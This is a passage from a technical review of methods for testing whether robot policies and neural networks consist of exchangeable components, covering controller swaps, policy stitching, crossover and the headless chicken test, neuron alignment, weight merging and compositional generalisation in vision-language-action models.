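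The 93% depends heavily on one exceptional controller, REACH D. Without it, the same calculation gives 68% for the REACH controller, 27% for its partners and 4% for the interaction. The effects are still almost as close to additive, but the partners matter more.

### Clean exchange when one controller does the whole task

The results in the table do not seem to fit a chain in which every phase has to succeed, so they may not show that this policy consists of four exchangeable parts, with reaching as the hardest. In such a chain, the success rates multiply. Suppose a poor REACH controller succeeds 20% of the time and a good one 80%, while a poor set of partners finishes the task 40% of the time and a good set 90%. Better partners then add 10 points after poor reaching (from 8% to 18%) and 40 points after good reaching (from 32% to 72%).

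In the actual results, the rest of the policy instead seemed to matter less when the reaching was better. Changing the partners moved success by 19 to 21 points with REACH A, B or C, but by only 9 points with REACH D, which is about the spread that chance would produce among four equally good policies.

The probe suggests that this is because REACH D learned to do more than reach. It completed the task in 88% of rollouts when it had control throughout, compared with 71% when its own GRASP, LIFT and PLACE controllers took over. The row for policy C also supports this explanation. Policy C's other three controllers almost never complete the task alone (0%, 0% and 2%), but when combined with them, the four REACH controllers scored 8%, 0%, 31% and 77%, close to their solo scores of 5%, 3%, 27% and 88%.

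So the exchange may succeed because REACH D performs nearly all of the task in whichever policy it joins, as the row-by-row sweeper would in the key-and-door room. Alternatively, REACH D might leave the peg in a position from which almost any controller could finish, even one that fails when it starts from the beginning.

To decide between these explanations, the tester could let REACH D finish its phase, then hold both arms still. If success stayed near 70%, REACH D must already have put the peg in the hole. The tester could also put controllers in the wrong places in the sequence. If REACH D worked just as well in the LIFT phase, its label would be a poor guide to what it does.

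Qin and colleagues compared the states in which the four REACH controllers left the robot, how smoothly they moved it and how long their paths were. On average, REACH D left the robot closer to the typical end state than the other three did, but REACH C moved more smoothly and took a shorter path. No single measure explained REACH D's success, and the researchers do not settle why it is so much better.

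### The door task and the blended controllers

Qin and colleagues repeated the test on a door-opening task with 30 rollouts per policy. The GRASP controller from policy A had a solo score of 73%, while the others scored 3% or less. Policy B never opened the door, and none of its controllers could do so alone. Policy B opened the door in 83% of rollouts when given policy A's GRASP controller, but still never opened it with the GRASP controller from C or D.

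This striking rescue occurred in only one of the four policies. Policies A and C succeeded at least 90% of the time with any GRASP controller. Policy D scored between 37% and 53%, with no clear relation to the solo scores.

The door results give further reason to doubt the phase labels. Three of the four REACH controllers opened the door in at least 96% of rollouts when they had control throughout. One of these was REACH D, yet policy D succeeded only 37% of the time, so its later controllers evidently lowered its success rate.

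PLACE C, with a solo score of 80%, did not rescue policy B at all. Qin and colleagues explain that the rollout had already failed by the time PLACE took over, so a good controller helps only if it acts early enough. That is plausible, but the same result would also be expected if PLACE C performs the whole task and needs to start near the beginning. Putting PLACE C in the GRASP phase would test this second explanation directly.

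The controllers in a swap test differ in many ways besides quality. To vary quality more directly, Qin and colleagues blended the weights of REACH D with those of each other REACH controller in the peg task:

θ_α = (1 − α)·θ_other + α·θ_D.

They increased α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 for each of the three pairs, giving 33 points. At each point they measured the blend's solo score and the success of the other controller's policy with the blend in place. The two measures correlated at 0.94. Halfway blends mostly failed, and so did the policies containing them. The blends probably failed because of competing conventions, meaning that the two networks arrange similar functions differently.

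This rules out the explanation that something about policy D other than its REACH controller's performance caused the earlier pattern. It does not show that the controller only reaches. If one controller performs nearly the whole task, its solo score and the policy's score measure almost the same thing, so we would expect a high correlation.

### Using solo scores to avoid swap tests

The probe can help decide which swaps need testing. Qin and colleagues compared several rules on the 48 possible swaps in the peg task. One rule accepted a new controller if its solo score was no more than 5 points below the old one's. It agreed with the measured result on whether the swap was better in 75% of cases. A rule that ran the whole policy and allowed the same 5-point drop also agreed in 75%. The best rule ran the whole policy only when the solo scores were less than 10 points apart. It agreed in 81%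 of cases and required half as much testing.

Running the whole policy should have won this comparison, but it didn't because of how the researchers defined the right answer. They counted any drop in success as a failure, even a single point, and measured the drop on the same 100 rollouts that the rule used. The rule was therefore wrong exactly when success stayed the same or fell by no more than 5 points, which happened in 12 of the 48 cases. The difference between two such success rates can have a standard error of up to 7 points, so many of those 12 answers could change on a rerun. With 30 rollouts per policy, where small drops were rarer, running the whole policy agreed with the researchers' answer in 85% of cases and the solo rule in 65%.

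Solo scores on a whole task can also fail to distinguish a good specialist from a useless controller, though the peg task doesn't reveal this. In the key-and-door room, a perfect fetching controller and a useless one would both score zero. If the components specialise, the tester has to score each on its own subtask. Even in these experiments, the probe was informative on only two of seven tasks. In one of the other five, every controller succeeded alone every time, and in the remaining four, almost none ever did.

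### When the interface is inside the network

The robot controllers could change places easily because they pass each other nothing but the state of the world. Components inside a network pass activations, and these have no fixed meaning. Devin, Gupta and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Modular Neural Network Policies for Multi-Task and Multi-Robot Transfer*, described the problem in policies with two modules. A task module *g* reads the positions of objects, and a robot module *f* combines its output with the robot's own joint positions to choose an action:

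action = f(g(task observations), robot observations).

If one arm has learned to open a drawer and another to push a block, the tester can combine the second arm's robot module with the drawer task module. But a robot module may learn a separate way of processing the output of each task module it trained with, in which case it won't work with a new one. Devin and colleagues tried to prevent this by training each module with several partners where possible, limiting the number of values passed between modules, and applying dropout. They reported success on new combinations in simulation.

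Jian, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Stitching*, exchanged the same kinds of module between separately trained policies. They found that the interface could differ even between policies trained for the same task on the same robot. The activations for different positions formed a similar pattern in each policy, but it was rotated or reflected from one policy to another. A swap could therefore fail even if the modules did identical jobs.

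Their solution, called relative representations, was to describe each activation by its similarity to a shared set of reference points. They chose 128 reference states, called anchors, by clustering states from rollouts. For each new state, the task module computes the cosine similarity between its encoding of that state and its encoding of each anchor. The robot module receives these 128 similarities instead of the raw encoding.

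Suppose one policy encodes a state as (3, 4) and two anchors as (1, 0) and (0, 1). The state's cosine similarities to the anchors are 0.6 and 0.8. A second policy uses the same code rotated by 90 degrees, so it encodes the state as (−4, 3) and the anchors as (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The raw encodings differ, but the similarities are again 0.6 and 0.8.

Both policies have to use these similarities during training, so a tester can't simply add them to a finished policy. The method also corrects only some mismatches. If two policies encode different information about an object, rotating the code won't make them compatible.

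Jian and colleagues tested eight new combinations of simulated arms and tasks, with 1,000 rollouts for each result and no further training. The combinations in E1–E3 were fairly close to what the modules had trained on, and those in E4–E8 were less similar. For comparison, they cut ordinary networks in two and joined halves from different policies.

| Combination | Success with alignment | Success without alignment | Halves of ordinary networks |
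|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 26.9% | 13.9% | 6.5% |
| E2 | 24.4% | 6.8% | 9.3% |
| E3 | 16.5% | 7.2% | 8.4% |
| E4 | 13.2% | 14.9% | 9.0% |
| E5 | 2.1% | 4.0% | 3.8% |
| E6 | 8.8% | 11.6% | 9.0% |
| E7 | 4.7% | 3.6% | 3.2% |
| E8 | 5.3% | 3.0% | 3.0% |

The last column, for the joined halves, serves as a sham control. In E1, the joined halves never touched the object but still "succeeded" in 6.5% of rollouts, presumably because the object sometimes started close enough to its goal. Success rates of 3–9% can therefore mean that the policy did nothing useful. Alignment clearly helped in E1–E3. In E5–E8, no method did much better than the joined halves, so those results provide little evidence about whether alignment works. The older approach of Devin and colleagues scored between 3% and 12% across the eight combinations.

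Some failures were only partial. In E7, the aligned policies touched the object in 42% of rollouts, compared with 13% for the unaligned ones, although neither group often moved it to the goal. A tester who recorded only success would have missed this difference in contact.

### What a trained adapter can hide

If a swap fails, the tester can train a small layer, called an adapter, to connect the two components. Researchers call this model stitching. Success with an adapter shows that the first component supplies enough information for the second to work, but the adapter may have learned part of the task itself.

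In the key-and-door room, an adapter repairs the interface if it turns the agent to face the direction the door controller requires. If it walks the agent to the door, it has replaced the door controller, but either exchange would pass the test.

Fitting the adapter without training it on the task is safer. The tester can run both original policies on the same recorded observations and find the rotation that best maps one policy's activations onto the other's. A rotation can correct a difference in coordinates but can't add a new skill. If the tester does train the adapter on the task, they should also train the same adapter with an untrained component. If that combination succeeds too, success with the trained component is weak evidence that the component contributed anything.

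Further training can hide the failure of a swap, as experiments by Jian and colleagues show. Without further training, the aligned policy succeeded in 40% of 20 trials on a real robot arm, while the unaligned policy and the joined halves of ordinary networks never succeeded. After further training in simulation, the aligned policy reached about 90% success there, and the other two reached about 70%. A tester who saw only these later results might conclude that all three swaps had largely worked.

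The same uncertainty arises when a new policy learns on top of old ones. *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Malagón, Ceberio and Lozano, 2024) freezes each policy after it has learned its task and adds a new module for the next task. The new module makes a weighted combination of the old policies' outputs, then adds the output of its own internal network. Because that network can adjust the combination or overwrite it, success on the new task doesn't show that the module reused the old policies. To find out, a tester would have to disable the internal network and see what the old policies can achieve without it.

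### Combining whole policies

A tester can also treat a whole policy as a component and combine it with another. The overall success rate shows whether the combination works, but not which skill failed. *DexCompose* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured the two skills separately. A simulated five-fingered hand had to hold an object while performing a second task, such as opening a door or pressing a button. The study combined four holding skills with four other tasks. Run alone, the holding policies always succeeded, and the others succeeded between 82% and 100% of the time.

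Running one policy after the other, with the gripping fingers frozen, succeeded in only 3.1% of rollouts. The preservation scores, which measure how much of each original ability remains in the combination, were 0.10 for holding and 0.49 for the second task. The combination therefore failed mainly because the hand lost the object, while the second policy was still fairly capable.

Huang and colleagues then assigned each skill its own fingers. They used an ablation test to find out which fingers the grip needed, holding some in place while gradually opening the others and checking whether the object stayed near the palm. The second policy controlled the wrist and the free fingers, and two small trained networks corrected the movements of each group. Overall success rose to 77.4%, with preservation scores of 0.81 for holding and 0.89 for the second task.

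Without the correction to the second task, success was still 69.2%, which is good evidence that the second policy still worked after the two were combined. Without the correction to the grip, success fell to 9.1%. The original holding policy no longer ran at this stage. The gripping fingers kept a recorded position, and the correction, trained over nearly 25 million simulated steps, stopped the object from slipping. The high score for holding therefore mostly reflects new learning rather than reuse, although the original policy had achieved the initial grip.

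The experiment also shows that the component that works best in isolation may work less well in combination. Holding a ball with the thumb and index finger was about 7% more reliable than holding it with the thumb, ring finger and little finger. But the robot also needed its index finger to open the door. It completed both tasks in 72% of rollouts with the two-finger grip, compared with 83% with the three-finger grip.

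### A combination that worked only on recordings

In *EndoRSI* (Ng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the task was to steer a motorised endoscope towards an opening and push it through. The researchers had recordings of two relevant skills, tracking a target in a pig's stomach and moving through a model colon. They proposed using the first skill to line up with the opening and the second to advance. A coding agent then checked whether the recordings supported this plan.

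The tracking endoscope tended to bend towards its target. The other endoscope moved forward mainly when it was bending little. Its forward command averaged 16.7 motor units in the quarter of frames with the least bending and under 0.6 in each of the other quarters. The agent therefore let the tracking policy steer and added a rule that issued a forward command of 16.7 units after four consecutive predictions of low bending. On recorded frames, the rule triggered more often when the target was well centred, as intended.

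On the real robot, the combination failed in all 16 attempts, and the operator had to make an emergency stop every time. Ng and colleagues then ended the test for safety. In the median attempt, the endoscope first lunged forward after 0.15 seconds. At 20 commands per second, the fourth prediction arrives at that point, so the policy must typically have predicted low bending from the start, even though the opening was always off-centre. Perhaps low bending usually indicated a centred target in the recordings, but in the new setting could also indicate that the policy had not recognised the opening.

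Only one learned policy ran in this test, because the forward push was a fixed rule based on the navigation recordings. Ng and colleagues had also prepared a version that switched between two learned policies, but they never ran it on the robot because it used the same two stages and also had no learned way to stop.

Replaying recordings could not have revealed the full danger, because the recorded frames did not change in response to the new commands. A slower physical test might have revealed it with less risk. The tester could start with the opening clearly off-centre, limit how quickly the forward command grows, and check that the rule does not trigger until the endoscope has lined up. In their later policies, Ng and colleagues limited the forward command's growth to at most 2 units at a time.

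## Crossing over and merging the weights of whole networks

Crossover cuts two whole parent networks, often at a random point, and makes a child from the pieces, so the tester doesn't have to decide beforehand where each component begins and ends, as in a swap test. If children regularly inherit abilities from both parents, those abilities may be located in pieces that the cut leaves intact. Researchers who evolve programs and networks have argued about this inference since the early 1990s, and the controls they developed are useful for testing policies.

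### Building blocks and Royal Roads

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, usually strings of zeros and ones, and copies the better-scoring ones more often. It makes new strings by mutation, which flips single bits, and by crossover. According to the building-block hypothesis, the algorithm works well when short patterns that raise the score can combine into longer ones that raise it further.

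Mitchell, Forrest and Holland (1992), in *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms*, designed a problem on which this should be easy to see. Their Royal Road function scores strings of 64 bits, divided into eight blocks of eight. A block earns 8 points when all its bits are ones. Each of the four pairs of blocks earns another 16 when complete, each half earns 32, and the whole string earns 64. A string of all ones therefore scores 8×8 + 4×16 + 2×32 + 64 = 256.

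Crossover helped, as expected. Over 50 runs, the algorithm took an average of 590 generations with crossover and 1,022 without it to find the perfect string. A hill climber, which improves a single string by mutation, never found it in 256,000 evaluations.

They then removed the rewards for pairs and halves, expecting the search to slow down, but it needed only 427 generations. With those rewards in place, a string with a completed pair had scored 32, while a string with one block scored 8, so copies of the higher-scoring string filled the population within a few generations. The zeros elsewhere in that string spread with it, which researchers call hitchhiking, and the population lost the blocks that other strings had completed in those places.

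In *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, the same group (Mitchell, Holland and Forrest) later compared the genetic algorithm with better hill climbers on a version that rewards only the eight single blocks. They give these averages for the first two methods and a formula for the third.

| Method | Evaluations to find the perfect string |
|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm with crossover | 61,334 |
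| Hill climber that accepts equal scores | 6,179 |
| Idealised genetic algorithm (calculated) | About 700 |

The winning hill climber flips one random bit at a time and keeps the change unless the score falls. Two other climbers, which moved only to higher scores, never finished. Mitchell and Forrest explain in *Fitness Landscapes* that accepting equal scores lets the search cross plateaus. Most of the landscape here is plateau, because a block with seven ones earns no more than a block with none.

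The hill climber's weakness is that it wastes mutations on blocks it has already completed. When one block remains, seven mutations in eight fall somewhere else. For *N* blocks, the expected time is about

E₁ · N · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N),

where E₁ is the time to complete a single block. With eight blocks of eight bits, E₁ is 301.2 and the total is 6,549, close to the observed 6,179. The idealised algorithm draws a fresh random string each time and immediately crosses any new block into a saved string. Its expected time for blocks of *K* bits is 2ᴷ · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N), or about 700 here. Nobody can use it in practice, because it has to recognise the right blocks in advance. But it shows that crossover could have made the search about nine times faster than hill climbing. The real algorithm was ten times slower, at least partly because of hitchhiking.

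A problem can consist entirely of clean building blocks and still give crossover no advantage over a simple competing method. Poor results from an evolutionary run are therefore weak evidence that a policy has no parts, because the population may have lost the parts before crossover could combine them.

### The headless chicken test

Good results are ambiguous too. Crossover changes a long stretch of the string at once, and a large random change can by itself free a search that is stuck. Jones (1995), in *Crossover, Macromutation, and Population-Based Search*, proposed a way to find out whether the parents are really exchanging anything useful. Jones's thesis, *Evolutionary Algorithms, Fitness Landscapes and Search* (1995), calls it the "headless chicken" test. It has three steps:

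1. Run the genetic algorithm many times and record how many evaluations it needs.
2. Run it again, but whenever it has chosen two parents, replace one of them with a new random individual. Leave the crossover operation itself unchanged.
3. Compare the two. If real parents do no better than random ones, crossover was acting as a large mutation, or macromutation.

Suppose one Royal Road parent has completed the first four blocks and another has completed the last four. Crossing them in the middle gives a perfect string. If a random string replaces the second parent, each of the four missing blocks has a 1 in 256 chance of being complete, and the chance that all four are complete is about 1 in 4.3 billion. Real crossover should easily outperform crossover with random strings whenever the population contains such a pair.

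Crossover often did no better than random variation. Jones found that some apparent gains from crossover were no larger than those from macromutation without a population. The macromutation hill climber picks two points in a single string and randomises the bits between them. Watson reports in *Analysis of recombinative algorithms on a non-separable building-block problem* that it solves the Royal Roads much faster than the genetic algorithm. In experiments on genetic programming, which evolves programs written as trees, crossover with randomly generated partners also did as well as, or better than, crossover with partners from the population.

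Fogel and Angeline (1999), in *Assessing the Relevance of Processing Building Blocks in Evolutionary Computation*, tried several kinds of crossover on systems of linear equations. Uniform crossover, which chooses the source of each element separately and so breaks up blocks as much as possible, gave significantly better solutions than cutting the parents at one or two points. In small populations, crossing with random partners matched or beat one- and two-point crossover. They conclude that the results do not support the building-block hypothesis. The results are certainly evidence against it as a general explanation of why crossover works. They are weaker evidence about problems that do have blocks, because each linear equation can tie many unknowns together, and neighbouring unknowns need not form a unit.

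Crossover passed the test in *Evolving A-Type Artificial Neural Networks* (Orr and Martin, 2011), which evolved the wiring of A-types, networks of identical logic gates that Alan Turing described in 1948. The crossover replaced a connected chunk of one parent with a connected chunk of the other and added new connections only along the boundary. The three tasks were copying *n* input bits to the output, reporting *n* successive bits of a sequence at once, and selecting one of *n* inputs.

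Evolution with crossover needed significantly fewer attempts than evolution with mutation alone on copying and on reporting successive bits, but there was no conclusive difference on selection. Orr and Martin then ran the headless chicken test on the two tasks where crossover had helped, making each random partner the same size as the parent it replaced. Crossover with real partners did better than crossover with random partners on both tasks.

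The pattern across tasks makes sense if crossover was moving useful parts. A network that copies ten bits can consist of ten small copying circuits, any of which would be useful to another network. But selecting an input requires a network to combine all its inputs, so a part of that network is less likely to be useful alone.

Real crossover may also have passed the test because members of an evolved population are often related. A chunk from a real partner may closely resemble the chunk it replaces, and so do less damage than a chunk from a random partner. But if that were the only reason, evolution with mutation alone should have done at least as well, since it makes even smaller changes, and it did worse on these tasks. A tester therefore needs to compare real crossover with both random partners and mutation alone. A third control, which makes random changes of the same size as those from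 real crossover, would improve the test further.

Recombination can also help when the parts don't correspond to subtasks. Sudholt (2014), in *How Crossover Speeds Up Building-Block Assembly in Genetic Algorithms*, studied a problem in which the score is the number of ones in a string, so each bit is its own building block, the smallest part the representation allows. Suppose a mutation turns 1100 into 1010. The score stays the same, but a search with crossover can keep both strings and combine them into 1110, which scores higher. Sudholt proved that, for a broad class of genetic algorithms, crossover at least halves the expected number of evaluations compared with the best mutation-only method, which needs roughly *e · n · ln n* for *n* bits. For 1,000 bits, the leading terms are about 18,800 without crossover and 9,400 with it.

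### The same neurons in a different order

With neural networks, the test can also fail because two parents that compute exactly the same function can still produce a useless child. This problem, called competing conventions, arises because nothing fixes the order of the neurons in a hidden layer. Suppose three neurons detect the key (A), the door (B) and a wall (C), and one parent stores them in the order ABC while the other stores them as CBA. A cut after the second neuron gives the children ABA and CBC. The first has no wall detector, and the second has no key detector.

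The number of equivalent orders grows very quickly. A layer of *n* neurons has *n*! of them. If the neurons use the tanh function, each one can also have its sign reversed, since tanh(−x) = −tanh(x). A neuron that contributes 3·tanh(2x) to the output does exactly the same job as one that contributes −3·tanh(−2x). Each neuron can have either sign, so the layer has

n! · 2ⁿ

equivalent forms, which is 48 for three neurons and about 3.7 billion for ten. With several hidden layers, the numbers multiply.

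Averaging the weights of the two tanh neurons produces a child that outputs zero for every input, even though its parents compute the same function. The incoming weights, 2 and −2, average to 0, and so do the outgoing weights, 3 and −3.

Even without reversed signs, most neurons will be in different positions in the two networks. If two networks have the same 100 neurons in unrelated random orders, on average only one neuron will be in the same position in both. If a child takes the first 50 neurons from one parent and the last 50 from the other, each neuron has a one in four chance of being missing from both halves. The child therefore lacks about 25 of the 100 neurons and has about 25 others twice.

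This can make the headless chicken test misleading whether crossover fails or passes. Crossover may fail even when both parents consist of excellent parts, because it scrambles them. It may also pass only because a child of two trained networks keeps about 75 of the useful neurons, while a child of one trained and one random network keeps only 50. The child of two trained networks may still be much worse than either parent, and evolution would then do better without crossover.

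A tester can measure this kind of damage by crossing a policy with a copy of itself whose neurons have been reordered. The copy behaves identically, so any drop in the child's performance comes from the order of the neurons and is not evidence of how the policy divides its work. If the policy succeeds in 90% of rollouts but the child succeeds in only 10%, a similar score from crossing the policy with a different one is uninformative.

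Orr and Martin's networks largely avoided the problem because crossover moved connected chunks of the wiring diagram, the gates had no fixed positions, and every gate output only zeros and ones.

### Aligning the neurons first

Uriot and Izzo (2020), in *Safe Crossover of Neural Networks Through Neuron Alignment*, matched the two parents' neurons before crossing the networks. They ran both parents on the same inputs, recorded each neuron's activity, and paired neurons whose activity was strongly correlated, since these presumably have similar functions. They then reordered the neurons to line up the pairs, moving each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights with it. Finally, they blended the two networks' weights in varying proportions, as Qin and colleagues did with the REACH controllers.

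Different matching rules can pair the same neurons differently. Suppose neuron 1 of the first network has correlations of 0.8 and 0.7 with neurons 1 and 2 of the second, and neuron 2 has correlations of 0.75 and 0.1. If every neuron in the first network is matched to its most correlated neuron in the second, both are matched to neuron 1, and the second network's neuron 2 is left out. Choosing the strongest pair first and then pairing the leftovers gives a total correlation of 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. The best one-to-one matching pairs them the other way round, for a total of 0.7 + 0.75 = 1.45. Uriot and Izzo tested the first and third rules. One-to-one matching also gives testers a useful check, because it only reorders each parent's neurons. The parent should behave exactly as before, and any difference indicates a bug.

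They also used canonical correlation analysis, which finds correlated combinations of neurons instead of single pairs, and then paired the neurons that contributed most to each combination.

Uriot and Izzo tested image classifiers, not policies. They trained 400 networks from different starting weights on each of two datasets and formed 200 pairs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the parents were about 40% accurate. Averaging the parents' weights without alignment gave 10% accuracy, the same as guessing. Alignment by canonical correlation raised this to 25%, about half the parents' advantage over guessing. On MNIST, a much easier set of handwritten digits, pairwise matching kept the error very low at every point between the two parents' weights.

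These results show that competing conventions caused much of the damage, and that alignment can repair some of it. The rest of the damage is harder to interpret, because some neurons in one network may have no counterpart in the other. On MNIST, an average of 203 pairs of neurons had a correlation of at least 0.7, in layers of 512 neurons. The remaining neurons may have been redundant, responded to noise, or performed their functions in a different way.

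Reordering also cannot align networks that divide their signals among neurons differently. Suppose one network has a neuron for *a* and another for *b*, while a second network has neurons for *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*, as in the two-neuron layer described earlier. If *a* and *b* are unrelated and vary equally, each neuron in the first network has a correlation of about 0.7, positive or negative, with both neurons in the second, so no order is better than any other. The tester cannot rotate one network's weights either, because each neuron applies its activation function separately, so a rotation would change what the network computes. This could be a serious limitation for tanh policies, since Saha and colleagues found parts in tanh networks that did not line up with single neurons.

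Policies require a few changes to the method. The two policies have to receive the same observations, even though they would visit different states if they acted for themselves, so a fair recording would include rollouts from each. With tanh neurons, the tester should also match strong negative correlations and then reverse the sign of one neuron's weights. Two neurons whose activity rises steadily during an episode will correlate even if one tracks the distance to the key and the other tracks the number of steps. Calculating the correlations separately for each phase of the episode would help to tell them apart.

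### Crossing behaviour instead of weights

One way to avoid the problem is to combine the parents' behaviour instead of their weights. Uriot and Izzo describe a method by Gangwani and Peng in which a child policy learns by imitation to combine the strengths of two parents. The order of the neurons no longer matters, because observations and actions mean the same thing for both parents even if their neurons don't.

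The child still needs a rule for which parent to imitate. Suppose one parent steers a cart round a pillar on the left and the other steers it round on the right. If the child averages their actions, it drives straight into the pillar, so it must imitate one parent for the whole manoeuvre. It may also reach states that neither parent visited, such as the point where one parent's route ends and the other's begins, where neither parent's actions are a reliable guide.

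This can be a good way to breed policies, but it is a poor test of their structure, because the child is a newly trained network and need not contain anything that was in its parents. A policy that memorised its routes can serve as a teacher just as well as one built from two controllers. Success shows that the parents' behaviours are compatible in the states where the child has to combine them.

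The tester can also run the headless chicken test here by replacing one parent with an untrained policy and giving the child the same amount of training. If the rule for choosing between parents always rejects the untrained one, the child will imitate the trained parent. Crossover between two trained parents should beat both this child and the better of the two parents. If it only matches the better parent, the other has contributed nothing useful.

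### Intact blocks that belong to different solutions

Even perfectly aligned parts can fail to mix. Watson's paper analyses a function that shows this, called "hierarchical if-and-only-if". It repeatedly divides a string into halves, down to single bits. Each block whose bits are all ones or all zeros earns points equal to its length. For strings of four bits, the scores are as follows.

| String | Single bits | Pairs | Whole string | Total |
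|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 or 1111 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| 0011 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| 0001 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 0101 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Both 0000 and 1111 get the maximum score, but crossing them in the middle produces 0011, which scores only 8. Each half still gets its full score, so 0011 scores twice as much as 0101, which has no intact pairs. It falls short of the maximum only because its halves belong to different solutions. In their first Royal Road paper, Mitchell and colleagues had already warned that crossing good solutions of different kinds could create "useless hybrids".

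The cart has the same problem if it passes the pillar in two manoeuvres, swinging out and swinging back. One parent swings out to the left and back to the right, and the other does the reverse. A child that inherits the first parent's swing out and the second parent's swing back moves left twice and leaves the track. Each manoeuvre works in the parent it came from, but reordering the neurons won't make the two compatible.

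A full swap test, which takes each half of the string from either parent, would give four combinations with scores of 12, 8, 8 and 12. The average is 10 whichever parent supplies the left half, and the same is true of the right half. In the additive table used for the robot controllers, the interaction would therefore explain all of the variation, compared with only 3–7% for those controllers. A tester who tried only one swap would see the score fall by a third and might wrongly conclude that the new half was defective.

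Small mutations can't easily repair the child. Every single-bit change to 0011 lowers its score from 8 to 6. Among strings of *N* bits, 2^(N/2) can't be improved by any single-bit change. For 64 bits, that is about 4.3 billion strings, and only two of them are perfect. Watson shows that the macromutation hill climber, which did so well on the Royal Roads, also fails here. To escape a string that is half zeros and half ones, it has to pick the right stretch and set every bit in it correctly by chance.

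Crossover can solve the problem if the population stays varied. For example, crossing 0011 with 1100 in the middle gives 0000 and 1111. Watson analyses a simple method that starts with a random string and its opposite, repeatedly crosses them at a random point, and keeps the children if the better one beats the better parent. Its expected time is at most *N*² steps for *N* bits, or 4,096 steps for 64 bits. Some cut always improves an imperfect string, because the string contains two neighbouring blocks that are each uniform but don't match, and cutting between them replaces one with its opposite so that they do.

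This proof relies on a convenient choice of parents. The second string is the opposite of the first, so crossing them is the same as flipping every bit on one side of the cut, and Watson accepts that one could call this a large mutation. But in a variant of the problem where the competing blocks are not opposites, that simple method fails, while a genetic algorithm with a full population still succeeds.

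A tester should try swapping a policy's component with several partners before deciding that it is not exchangeable. If swaps fail because the policies learned incompatible solutions, the policies should fall into groups. Those that pass the pillar on the left should be able to exchange manoeuvres with one another, as should those that pass on the right, but swaps between the groups should fail. If swaps fail because the networks' neurons are in different orders, they should also fail within the groups until the tester aligns the networks.

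### Merging networks with a common ancestor

Merging means combining the weights of two trained networks into one network without further training. One form is the aligned averaging that Uriot and Izzo used. Another merges two copies of the same trained network after each has been trained further on a different task. Such copies usually merge more easily than networks trained from scratch, because they start with the same neurons in the same order and the extra training often changes the weights only a little.

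Suppose an ancestor's tanh neuron contributes 3·tanh(2x), and extra training turns it into 3·tanh(2.2x) in one copy and 3.2·tanh(2x) in the other. Averaging the weights gives 3.1·tanh(2.1x). At x = 0.5, the two copies output 2.401 and 2.437, and the merged neuron outputs 2.424, which is close to the middle. The two neurons with opposite signs also had matching outputs, but averaging their weights gave zero. The merge therefore depends on how close the weights are, which agreement in behaviour does not guarantee.

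Evolutionary researchers had used common ancestry for the same purpose. Uriot and Izzo describe NEAT, a method that evolves networks by gradually adding neurons and connections. NEAT marks each neuron's origin, and crossover combines only neurons with the same origin, so it doesn't need to search for corresponding neurons. The separately trained REACH controllers had no common ancestor and were not aligned before blending, and their halfway blends mostly failed.

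Two copies of the same network can't always be merged by averaging. If the extra training is long or the tasks are very different, their weights can move far apart, and the average may fall in a region where neither copy's solution works. Averaging may also fail if the copies learn to pass the pillar on opposite sides.

To see what a merge says about components, write the ancestor's weights as θ₀ and the changes from the two kinds of extra training as δ_A and δ_B. The merged network is

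θ₀ + α·(δ_A + δ_B).

Setting α = ½ averages the two copies, while α = 1 includes both changes in full. Suppose the ancestor policy fetches keys but rarely opens anything, and one copy trains on doors and the other on chests. With α = 1, a tester might find these success rates.

| Policy | Doors | Chests |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 20% | 20% |
| With the door training | 90% | 15% |
| With the chest training | 25% | 90% |
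| With both | 80% | 85% |

The interaction used for pairs of ablated components also applies here. For doors, it is 80 − 90 − 25 + 20 = −15 points, so the two changes interfere slightly. For chests, it is 85 − 15 − 90 + 20 = 0. Each change keeps nearly all of its effect when the other is present. Removing either one from the merged policy harms mainly its own task, which is a double dissociation between the two sets of weight changes.

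A double dissociation between changes is weaker evidence than one between components. Both changes may be spread across every weight in the network, and small changes in unrelated directions often interfere very little. As a control, the tester can run a version of the headless chicken test, replacing the door training with random changes of the same size in each layer and adding them to the chest policy. If chests still open in about 85% of rollouts, the chest skill survives almost any change of that size, so its survival after the door training is little evidence of how the policy is organised.

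The merged policy may also succeed because of a part that neither change contains. In this example, both copies inherited their ability to fetch keys from the ancestor, and the extra training may have adjusted only what happens afterwards. The merge would then have combined two ways of opening things and left a single shared fetching component unchanged. But the merge could equally have worked if the ancestor had no separate fetching component. Ablating the fetching component in the ancestor, both copies and the merged policy would help distinguish these cases, because removing a shared component should have the same effect in all four.

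Finally, the tester can add the weight change from door training to a policy that started from different random weights. This will probably fail, because neurons in the same position no longer have the same role in both networks. If it works once the two policies' neurons are aligned, the change can transfer between independently initialized networks, which is much closer to how an exchangeable component should behave.

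## Asking one policy for new combinations of known skills

Crossing and merging require access to the weights of two networks. If a policy follows instructions, a tester can test recombination on that policy alone by asking it to combine skills that were never paired in training.

Most of the policies in these experiments are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. A VLA begins as a network trained on images and text, then learns to turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. Engineers usually fine-tune it (train it further) on demonstrations from their own robot and tasks. A VLA has no module labelled "grasp" or "place", so the tester uses the written instruction to define the skills.

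### A grid with empty cells

The tester lists the options for each step of a task and arranges them in a grid. The policy is trained on some of the cells and tested on the others. Every row and column needs at least one trained cell, because otherwise the test would require a skill that the policy never learned. The policy also has to do well on the trained cells, or its failures on the others wouldn't be evidence about recombination.

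In *Same Scene, Different Task*, Yang, Na and colleagues (2026) built such a grid from four cubes and four plates in the same four colours. The simulated robot must pick up one cube and place it on one plate, which makes 16 combinations. They provided 50 demonstrations of each same-colour combination, such as the red cube on the red plate. These four combinations cover all four picking skills and all four placing skills, and leave 12 to test. The researchers fine-tuned three VLAs in the ordinary way and with their own method, CRAFT.

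| Model | Ordinary: demonstrated | Ordinary: new | CRAFT: demonstrated | CRAFT: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 100.0% | 8.4% | 99.0% | 84.2% |
| π0 | 100.0% | 2.8% | 94.0% | 64.3% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 98.8% | 1.1% | 99.0% | 72.1% |

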